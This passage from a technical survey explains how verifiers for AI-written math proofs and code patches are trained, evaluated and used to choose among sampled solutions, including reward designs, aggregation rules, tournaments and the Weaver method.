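Training more than doubled the verifier's precision on proofs. On the final-answer problems, the trained verifier accepted far fewer solutions, but those it accepted were only two points more likely to be right, which is within the noise. A stricter prompt had much the same effect without training.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the verifier mainly learned to be stricter and to detect stylistic faults such as missing justifications. A solution can reach the right answer through a poor argument, so the low true positive rate on final answers is not necessarily a fault. But if the verifier had become better at mathematics, its precision should have risen.

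This result comes from one model trained on a small, noisy dataset, so it doesn't show that a verdict-only reward always fails. Shi and Jin's verifier improved greatly with the same kind of reward, but its training labels were more reliable.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with the credit scale described above instead of rewarding only the verdict, so a rejection for the wrong reason earned half the reward.

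They then made three further changes:

- **Extra annotation.** Experts graded more proofs, chosen because they were hard to judge, which brought the total to about 2,000. Most were wrong, so the verifier became too ready to reject.
- **Repaired proofs.** The models that had written the wrong proofs revised them using the experts' corrections. Stronger models checked the results, and about 1,200 repaired proofs joined the training set as correct examples.
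- **Eight passes.** The final system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are positive.

The team tested each version on 94 proofs that it had kept out of training:

| Version | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the critique | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
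| Critique reward and extra annotation | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| The same, with repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| The same, with eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

The repaired proofs made the largest difference. If half of the 94 proofs are valid, a single proof shifts TPR or TNR by about two percentage points, so the critique reward's advantage over the verdict-only reward is too small to be certain. The jump from the repaired proofs is much less likely to be due to chance.

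The trained verifier beat GPT-5.5-xhigh, a far better prover, but the trained verifier had several advantages. Its training set included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it could learn where attempts at a particular problem tend to go wrong. The experts had also graded the training and test proofs by the same rules. GPT-5.5-xhigh lost most of its points by being too strict, while the trained verifier had many examples of how strict these experts were. The trained verifier also received a reference solution, which the models tested on the main benchmark did not. A fairer test would use new problems, different graders and no reference solution.

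### Rejecting a proof after a single objection

The eight-pass rule is a form of pessimistic aggregation, in which a single failed check rejects the proof. Huang and colleagues argue that this suits proofs because errors are hard to find. If only a minority of checks find an error, a majority vote will accept the proof. When a model rejects a proof, it usually gives a specific reason, and a strong model's reason is usually sound.

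Suppose each check rejects a flawed proof with probability a and a valid proof with probability b. If n checks are independent and one rejection is enough:

TNR = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

TPR = (1 − b)ⁿ

With a = 0.3, b = 0.02 and seven checks, the TNR is 92% and the TPR is 87%. A majority vote over the same checks would reject only 13% of the flawed proofs. But if b is 0.1, the TPR falls to 48%, so the rule needs a verifier that rarely raises false alarms.

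Repeated checks by one model are far from independent. If every valid proof had the same 81.4% chance of passing each of Kong and colleagues' checks, and the checks were independent, only 19% of valid proofs would pass all eight, but 79.4% did. Because the verifier mostly gave the same verdict each time it checked a proof, requiring eight passes rejected few more valid proofs than a single check would, and still accepted 15% of the flawed ones.

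Huang and colleagues made extra checks more effective by varying which part of the proof the model checks. Their method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping at the first error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, with up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of flawed proofs, up from about 66%, but accepted only 85% of the proofs that human graders had marked correct, down from 92%. Some of that drop probably reflects real errors that the graders had missed.

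Mahdavi and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They split proofs into single steps and accepted a proof only if GPT-OSS-120B approved every step. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but the true positive rate fell from 79% to 36%. Checking smaller pieces gives the verifier more chances to wrongly reject a correct proof, which may explain the weaker result.

Using different models is another way to make the checks less alike. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs with access to a reference solution for each problem. A majority vote had a precision of 74.4% and a true positive rate of 91.2%. Requiring all three models to accept lowered the true positive rate to 77.7% and raised precision to 85.5%, which means about one in seven accepted proofs was still flawed.

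A third option is to vary the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes two common failures, in which a verifier either repeats the flawed step and approves it or fills a gap with its own argument without mentioning the gap. One prompt uses this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the real error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. But some prompts rejected more than a third of the valid proofs, so requiring every check to accept would have rejected too many valid proofs. The final version uses a revised set of prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks do.

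### Larger training sets with less expert work

Yang and colleagues replaced most of the human grading with agreement between models. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five verdicts matched. They sorted the proofs into 30 groups by problem source, generator and method of writing, and people checked a sample from each. If the human and model verdicts disagreed too often, the team dropped the whole group.

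Eighteen groups passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. They were combined with human-written proofs and some deliberately poor ones to form a training set of 20,904 examples. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for grading everything by hand. However, the unanimity rule removes the proofs on which models disagree, which are probably the ones a verifier most needs to learn from. It also can't remove errors that all three models share.

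The reward depended only on the verdict, and this made training unstable. Early on, the verifier tended to accept proofs after a brief, superficial check, and was often right by luck. One standard way of weighting the training updates reinforced these short checks until the verifier wrote almost nothing, while another led to longer and longer repetitive text. The team combined the two. If the verifier writes G checks of a proof, and check i has Lᵢ tokens, each of its tokens gets the weight

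wᵢ = 0.6 / (G·Lᵢ) + 0.4 / (L₁ + … + L_G)

The first term gives every check the same total weight regardless of length, and the second gives every token the same weight. A separate model flagged repetitive or garbled reasoning in up to 2% of outputs, and those outputs received no reward even if the verdict was right. Without this filter, training could collapse within five to ten steps of such text appearing.

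Accuracy on 238 human-graded proofs rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter verifier and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%. Even after its gain, the smaller verifier accepted about 43% of the wrong proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues' warning about style also applies here. About 94% of the human-written proofs in the training set were correct, so a verifier could learn to mark proofs as correct because they sound human. On test proofs rewritten in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article, training improved the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 on the originals. On the test set where the keyword rule scored 65%, this verifier scored 75.7%, about the same as Mahdavi and colleagues' small classifier, although only the classifier had trained on proofs from the same collection.

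*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) takes its step labels from the proof assistant Lean. A strong model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a formal version of the same step. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The sentences before the first failure count as correct and the rest as incorrect. Another model reads Lean's error message and tries to separate mathematical errors from coding errors. This method produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human grading.

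The reward covers the individual steps as well as the verdict. For a flawed proof:

reward = 0.7·(share of correct steps accepted)·(share of incorrect steps rejected) + 0.3·(1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

The two shares are multiplied, so a verifier can't earn the first part by accepting every step, or by rejecting every step of a proof that starts correctly.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter verifier reads ordinary text and doesn't need Lean. Training raised its balanced accuracy on human-graded olympiad proofs from 53.8% to 66.4%. The same model reached 57.0% when trained instead on human-labelled steps from an older dataset of solutions to short-answer problems. Much larger models did better without special training: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4%.

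The method could keep up with stronger generators, because Lean can check a step that no available expert would have time to grade. But the negative labels are unreliable. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labeled faulty from each of the two largest error categories, it judged 13 in each category to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these are correct steps whose formal versions failed for technical reasons. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject valid mathematics.

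### Judging proofs one at a time or in a tournament

A verifier can also pick the best of several proofs by comparing them directly. In a knockout tournament, it compares two proofs at a time and drops the loser. In a full pairwise tournament, it compares every pair and picks the proof with the most wins.

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether tournaments work better than judging each proof separately. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two verifiers and two problem sets, and neither method was consistently better. One set had only 29 problems, so each problem accounted for 3.4 percentage points. Judging proofs separately worked better with more verdicts per proof, up to about 32.

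Judging 256 proofs takes 8,192 model calls with 32 separate verdicts on each, 32,640 with a full pairwise tournament, and 255 with a knockout. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the knockout with the more careful separate verdicts. The knockout reduces the field to 16 proofs, and the verifier then judges each of these 32 times, for a total of about 750 calls. On one USAMO problem at the limit of GPT-OSS-120B's ability, with that model as both generator and verifier, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did.

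A tournament always produces a winner, even if every proof is wrong, so only a separate verdict on each proof can show that none is good enough. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, had written for the two hardest problems in their USAMO tests. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so about 85% of its verdicts were correct even though every proof it accepted was flawed. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution did not solve the problem, and neither did a majority vote over five verdicts.

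## Verifiers for code

Code is easier to grade than a written proof because a computer can run it. Researchers can label training solutions by testing them, and a verifier can run the code before scoring it. But tests cover only part of what a program should do, so some training labels are wrong.

Much recent work is about repairing real software. The generator is an agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. It receives an issue (usually a bug report) and the project's code, called the repository, and submits a set of edits called a patch. The standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues from GitHub. A patch solves an issue if it passes hidden tests that check that the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works.

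Some verifiers read the patch, often along with a record of the agent's reasoning, commands and command output. Others write new tests and run them on each patch. A system can also combine the two.

### Training a verifier on an agent's attempts

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe one of the earlier verifiers that score solutions by reading them. They first built SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench. Each task needs a working installation of the project as it was when someone reported the issue. Setting up these installations took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time.

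The team then built and used the verifier as follows:

1. Sample attempts at the tasks from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the generator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that the team had fine-tuned.
2. Run each task's tests to label the attempts as successes or failures.
3. Select 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the same Qwen model to read an attempt and answer "YES" or "NO".
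5. For each new issue, sample several attempts from the generator and submit the patch with the highest score, which is the probability of "YES", as in GenRM.

The generator solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. When the verifier chose among 16 attempts per issue, this rose to 32.0%. Perfect selection would have given 42.8%, so the verifier captured about half of the possible improvement. The verifier was the same size as the generator and started from the same model, so the generator's main advantage was having 16 attempts.

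With eight attempts per issue, a verifier trained only on GPT-4o's and Claude's attempts levelled off at around 22%, compared with 27% for one also trained on the generator's own attempts. In a separate experiment with a different agent design, results with a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four attempts per issue, whether the generator had 7 or 32 billion parameters, while results with a 32-billion-parameter verifier were still improving at eight.

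### Reading, running tests, and doing both

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of verifier on the same patches. The generator had 32 billion parameters and made 26 attempts per issue. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter reading verifier on 5,700 attempts, in much the same way as Pan and colleagues. For the other kind, they trained a 32-billion-parameter agent to explore the repository and write scripts of ten tests. The system kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests and ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed.

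| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Test-based verifier alone | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

The combined method first keeps the patches with the highest reading scores, then removes those that do worse on the existing tests. For each remaining patch, it adds the reading score to the number of new tests passed. Since the reading score is between 0 and 1, it mostly breaks ties. A patch that passes eight tests and has a reading score of 0.3 gets 8.3, which beats a patch with seven passes and a score of 0.9 (7.9) but loses to one with eight passes and a score of 0.6 (8.6).

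The two verifiers improved on a single attempt by 8.4 and 9.3 points when used separately, and by 16.6 points when used together, which is nearly the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that they make different mistakes, because a second verifier that failed on the same patches would have added little.

The tests often did not distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Many tests passed even on the original, buggy code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed on a correct patch, mainly because of errors in the tests. For a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed on an incorrect patch and failed on a correct one.

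A reading verifier rarely produces ties, but the agent's own account can mislead it. When Jain and colleagues examined a failed attempt that the verifier had accepted, its attention was concentrated on passages where the agent said it had fixed the issue and handled the edge cases. Selecting solutions with a verifier that read only the patch solved 37.6% of issues, and letting it also read the record of the agent's work raised this to 42.8%. The team concluded that the verifier relied heavily on the agent's thoughts, but removing only the thoughts lowered the result just to 41.4%. Most of the record's benefit must therefore have come from its other contents, such as command output, which can be good evidence that a patch works.

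The project's existing tests alone raised the reading verifier's result from 42.9% to 47.4%, over half of the total gain from adding tests. This helps only in projects that already have good tests. Writing more tests was a better use of computation than generating more patches. Starting from 16 attempts per issue, five more runs of the test-writing agent raised the result from 47.6% to 49.3%, while five more patch attempts raised it to 48.4%.

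### Strong verifiers with weaker generators

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger verifiers on patches from two generators of about 30 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, and GPT-5 judged the patches. The judge saw only the final patch, so the agent's account of its work could not influence the judgment.

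In the team's own method, Claude explored the repository and wrote a rubric for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked whether a patch met each item, and the patch's score was the weighted share of items it met. The table shows the share of issues solved when each method chose one of 16 patches.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
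| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Model-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 reading the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With much stronger models doing the checking, the selection gap was still about 11 points. The tests were barely better than a text comparison that picks the patch most like the others, which needs no verifier.

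Some of the remaining errors may be in the hidden tests. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed these tests but scored poorly on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause of the bug or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as having little value, for example because they required one particular fix when others would work. GPT-5 had also scored the patches against the rubric, so human reviewers might give a different split.

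### Small verifiers with stronger generators

The reverse case, where the generator is the better programmer, is more relevant to supervising future models. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reading verifier with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The strongest generator in their tests, Qwen3-Coder-Max, solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. The verifier's underlying model reached only about 55% when the team trained it as an agent.

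With 32 attempts per issue, SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score to 74.6%. Older verifiers gave almost no benefit. The SWE-Gym verifier reached 65.4%, slightly worse than a single attempt. DeepSWE's verifiers, which build on those of R2E-Gym, reached 66.2% when reading solutions and 67.6% when running tests.

Older reading verifiers may have done poorly with stronger generators because they could not read most of the attempts, rather than because they missed the mistakes in them. Most had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the records in Shum and colleagues' tests were short enough to fit. Their own approach reached 67.4% with this limit and 74.4% with a limit of 256,000 tokens, which let it score every attempt.

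SWE-RM also had more training data. In the team's experiments, more attempts per issue could worsen results when the verifier had trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, but generally kept improving them when it had trained on more than 20,000. The training attempts came from Qwen3-Coder models and Claude, so the verifier had already seen mistakes from the kind of generator it was judging. The result shows that a weaker programmer can help a stronger one, but not that the same verifier would help with an unfamiliar generator.

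A patch may look right on its own and still fail because of code elsewhere in the repository. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier to look for such problems without running the project. It writes two to four questions about the issue, searches the repository for answers, and then judges the patch. The team measured AUC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct patch above a random incorrect one. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless reached 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for DeepSWE's execution-free verifier. The patches came from several generators, so these results don't show how well Dockerless would judge patches from a single, much stronger model.

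Both Dockerless and GPT-5.4 were given a known correct patch for comparison, while the older verifiers were designed to work without one. Dockerless is therefore useful for producing training data from issues that people have already fixed, but not for checking a patch to a new issue. The repository search also contributed less than the headline result suggests, since the trained verifier still scored 78.3% without any questions.

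### Code reviewers that explain their objections

Unlike a verifier that only ranks patches, a model that reviews code has to tell a person what is wrong, and each false alarm wastes that person's time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Both models started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint, and CriticGPT had less further training than ChatGPT, so the reviewer was not a more powerful model in general.

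To get reliable examples of bugs, the team paid programmers to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

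Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The team controlled this by sampling 28 critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

critique score + b · (number of passages flagged)

Here the critique score comes from a model trained to predict human rankings, and a larger b favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training future models. Their tests also used mostly short pieces of code and did not require looking through a repository.

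OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. They deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to ignore a tool that is often wrong. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct)·(cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect)·(cost of a false alarm)

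Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a real bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only ten minutes to fix later, the chance has to exceed 75%. A reviewer should therefore report serious bugs even at low confidence, but leave out most minor ones.

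When GPT-5 saw only the proposed change, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole repository and the ability to run code let it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance for verifiers that provide training rewards, because they consider missed errors worse than false alarms in that setting.

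The reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's code generator, are the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of the proposed changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The last two percentages are only a rough guide to precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. They also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

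### The cost of checking

Finding one fault in a patch can take much less work than writing the patch. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different computation budgets and measured how many known bugs it found. It caught a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. As the budget shrank, performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code, possibly because the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the generator. The test may understate how much computation review needs, because it included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found.

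The time a verifier takes can be a smaller concern than the tokens it uses. When Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to score attempts during training, its repository search took only 7.2% of the total time per attempt, because the agent took far longer to write each patch.

Checking takes much more compute when a verifier has to read many long records. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this for DeepSWE-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter generator that made 16 attempts per issue. Generating the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and checking them with a combination of reading and tests took about 1,050,000. Token counts somewhat overstate the compute needed for checking, because models process text faster than they write it, but the amount is clearly still substantial.

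Most of the checking tokens went on reading all 16 records, so Han and colleagues replaced this step with a cheaper filter. While the generator works, it produces internal states, the lists of numbers that represent the text it is processing. The filter compares these with stored states from successful and failed attempts at other tasks:

margin = (distance to nearest failure) − (distance to nearest success)

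A positive margin means the attempt looks more like a success. The filter combines these margins with a simple trained scorer and keeps the best half of the attempts for the tests and the reading verifier. This cut the tokens used for checking to about 392,000, and the share of issues solved went from 59.3% to 60.1%. The filter needs access to the generator's internal states, which companies with closed models usually don't provide.

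Another way to save money is to check the agent while it works. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to score each action an agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives and the verifier chooses among them. The main generator was MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger programming model than the verifier.

| Method with MiniMax-M2.7 | Issues solved | Relative cost |
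|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Generator picks the best of its own three attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Small verifier checks actions | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Perfect selection from three attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 |

The agent had to suggest alternatives for only 3.4% of its actions, which kept the cost low. The cost figure of 1.09 excludes running the small verifier. Results varied by about a percentage point between runs, so the true gain could be smaller than 1.7 points. An untrained version of the same small model reached 76.9% at a cost of 1.20, so training mainly reduced the cost.

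MiniMax-M2.7 did much worse at judging its own finished work. Perfect selection from three attempts would have added 6.7 points, but the model's own choices added only 0.4 and cost more than three times as much as a single attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in the same test, gaining 1.7 of a possible 8.0 points.

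## Choosing one solution out of many

A system that samples many solutions and picks one can fail because no sample is correct, which limits its coverage, or because it picks a wrong solution when a correct one was available, which creates the selection gap.

Researchers usually estimate coverage from a fixed set of N samples per problem. If c of them are correct, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct solution is

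pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Coverage is the average over all problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also chose answers by majority vote and with reward models. Over the same range, accuracy for the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so the gap between its accuracy and coverage grew from 42 to 57 points.

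When a program could check the solutions, raising the chance that at least one was correct also raised the number of problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The projects' own tests identified the successful patches.

Coverage can make a model look more capable than it is. The tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample per problem, and 57% when any of 10,000 samples could count. Many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a verifier that checks the reasoning could justifiably reject.

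### Six rules for choosing

1. Highest score (best-of-n): score every solution and return the one with the highest score.
2. Majority vote: group the solutions by final answer and return the most common answer.
3. Weighted vote: group the solutions by final answer, add up the scores in each group, and return the answer with the highest total.
4. Filter, then vote: discard every solution that scores below a threshold and take a majority vote among the rest.
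5. Knockout tournament: compare solutions in pairs, drop the losers, and repeat until one is left.
6. Full pairwise tournament: compare every solution with every other and return the one with the most wins.

Suppose a generator writes six solutions to a problem. Three give the answer 12, with scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.40. Two give 15, with scores of 0.60 and 0.55. One gives 18 and scores 0.90. The first four rules choose three different answers:

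| Rule | Support for 12 | Support for 15 | Support for 18 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 18 |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | 12 |
| Weighted vote | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 12 |
| Filter at 0.5, then vote | 0 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | 15 |

The result of filtering depends on the threshold. At 0.7, only the solution with the answer 18 would remain, and at 0.3 the rule would become a plain majority vote.

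A majority vote doesn't use the verifier, so a bad verifier can't affect it, but it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reaches the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. With more samples, the vote becomes increasingly certain to be wrong. Best-of-n can find a rare right answer, but it relies on a single score, and its accuracy can fall when n is large.

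When the verifier is weak, a weighted vote is often a good compromise between a majority vote and best-of-n. Montgomery and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter verifier was trained only on mathematics, but it also helped a 32-billion-parameter generator answer science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark. With 32 solutions per question, a majority vote was right 63.5% of the time, best-of-n 63.9% and a weighted vote 65.0%.

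### What tournaments need from a verifier

Chen, Pan and colleagues proved that a knockout tournament can find a correct solution even when correct solutions are rare. Let p be the chance that a sampled solution is correct, and q the chance that one comparison picks the correct solution over an incorrect one. With N solutions and K comparisons per match:

chance of failure ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉·exp(−2K·(q − 0.5)²)

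The first term is the chance that no solution is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct solution is knocked out in one of the log₂ N rounds. With p = 0.1, q = 0.7, and N and K both 64, the system fails less than 4% of the time. It needs 4,096 model calls, 64 to write the solutions and 4,032 to compare them.

The proof assumes that q is above 0.5 for every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. A single wrong solution that usually beats correct ones breaks this assumption. The paper also analyses a league, in which each solution is compared with K random opponents and the solution with the highest win rate is selected. A correct solution can lose some matches and still be selected, but so can a wrong solution with an unusually high win rate.

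Tournaments are useful for programs, which have no short final answer to vote on. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that groups programs by behaviour and has a model compare representatives of different groups. The system randomises which program comes first, because position can bias the model's choice. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout in which several verifiers, each judging a different aspect, vote on every match. The evidence for tournaments on proofs is mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a strong verifier scoring each proof separately beat both kinds of tournament.

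### How a larger pool can help the verifier

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found that a verifier's choices became more accurate as the pool grew to 200 solutions, even though it had more wrong solutions to reject. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, served as both generator and verifier. They looked only at questions with at least one correct solution in the pool, so rising coverage could not explain the result. They also left out questions that a majority vote already answered correctly.

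"Sample, Scrutinize and Scale" reports that a verifier can get better at choosing a correct solution as the pool grows, an effect it calls implicit scaling. It attributes this to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some skip steps or contain harmless slips, and a verifier may reject them. Suppose one correct solution in ten is rigorous enough to score 0.95, the others score 0.6, and the best wrong solution scores 0.8. The verifier then chooses correctly only if the pool contains a rigorous solution. The chance of that is 41% with five correct solutions and 99% with 50. The benefit disappears if the larger pool also contains a wrong solution that scores above 0.95.

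On one competition problem, only one of 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, and 124 gave the answer 1. The verifier scored the correct solution 0.98 and none of the 124 above 0.36, so best-of-n found the right answer. A weighted vote would almost certainly have missed it, because even an average score of 0.01 would give the 124 solutions a higher total than the single correct one.

The system checked each solution 50 times, first rewriting it as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs. When the three best solutions had similar scores but different answers, the verifier compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. It looked for the points where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each one. Language models often overlook an error when they read a solution alone, but can recognise it when something points to its location, as a disagreement between two solutions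 does.

| Problems solved by Gemini 1.5 Pro | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Verifier, without comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Verifier, with comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Comparisons helped most on MATH and LiveBench Math. On MATH, the top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores alone barely distinguished them. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences on AIME amount to only a few problems.

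The team also had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper and generally weaker model, check the solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro. This solved more problems than a majority vote on AIME (7) and LiveBench Reasoning (84), but fewer on MATH (456). Full checking with Pro would cost about $650 per question, compared with $12 when using Flash with an initial round that discards poor solutions.

### Weaver: combining many weak verifiers

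A system can also use many different verifiers instead of running one verifier many times. Weaver, developed mainly at Stanford, does this with very few labels. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) illustrates the difficulty of selecting a correct answer with Llama 3.3 70B, which generated 100 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. At least one answer was correct for 82.8% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for a single attempt.

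Part of this 37-point gap comes from guessing. With four options per question, 100 random guesses would almost always include the right one. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 95.2% coverage, probably because its answers were more varied.

The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but this gives bad verifiers as much weight as good ones. In tests by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, weighting verifiers by how well they performed raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. Learning such weights normally takes many labelled answers. Weaver estimates them mainly from how often the verifiers agree:

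1. Label the answers to about 1% of the questions, typically five to ten. Use these labels to estimate the share of answers that are correct and to set thresholds for acceptance.
2. Convert every score to "accept" or "reject". Drop verifiers that accept an implausible share of answers. If 20% to 80% of the answers are correct, for example, drop any verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range.
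3. Estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) of each remaining verifier from the pattern of agreement.
4. Calculate the probability that each answer is correct and return the most probable one.

The third step works because accurate verifiers agree with one another more often than chance would predict. Let π be the share of correct answers. If two verifiers make mistakes independently, then

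P(both accept) = π·TPR₁·TPR₂ + (1 − π)·(1 − TNR₁)·(1 − TNR₂)

Suppose half of the answers are correct. Two verifiers that each have a TPR and TNR of 0.8 will both accept 34% of the answers. If one of them guesses at random instead, both will accept only 25%. Weaver can count these agreements without knowing which answers are right. It then searches for the error rates that best fit both the agreement counts for all pairs of verifiers and each verifier's acceptance rate.

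The last step multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR) for each acceptance, as in the earlier precision example, and by (1 − TPR) / TNR for each rejection. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, these factors are 3 and 1/7. For one with a TPR of 0.6 and a TNR of 0.5, an acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Three acceptances from such verifiers multiply the odds by about 1.7, far too little to offset one rejection from the better verifier, which divides them by 7.

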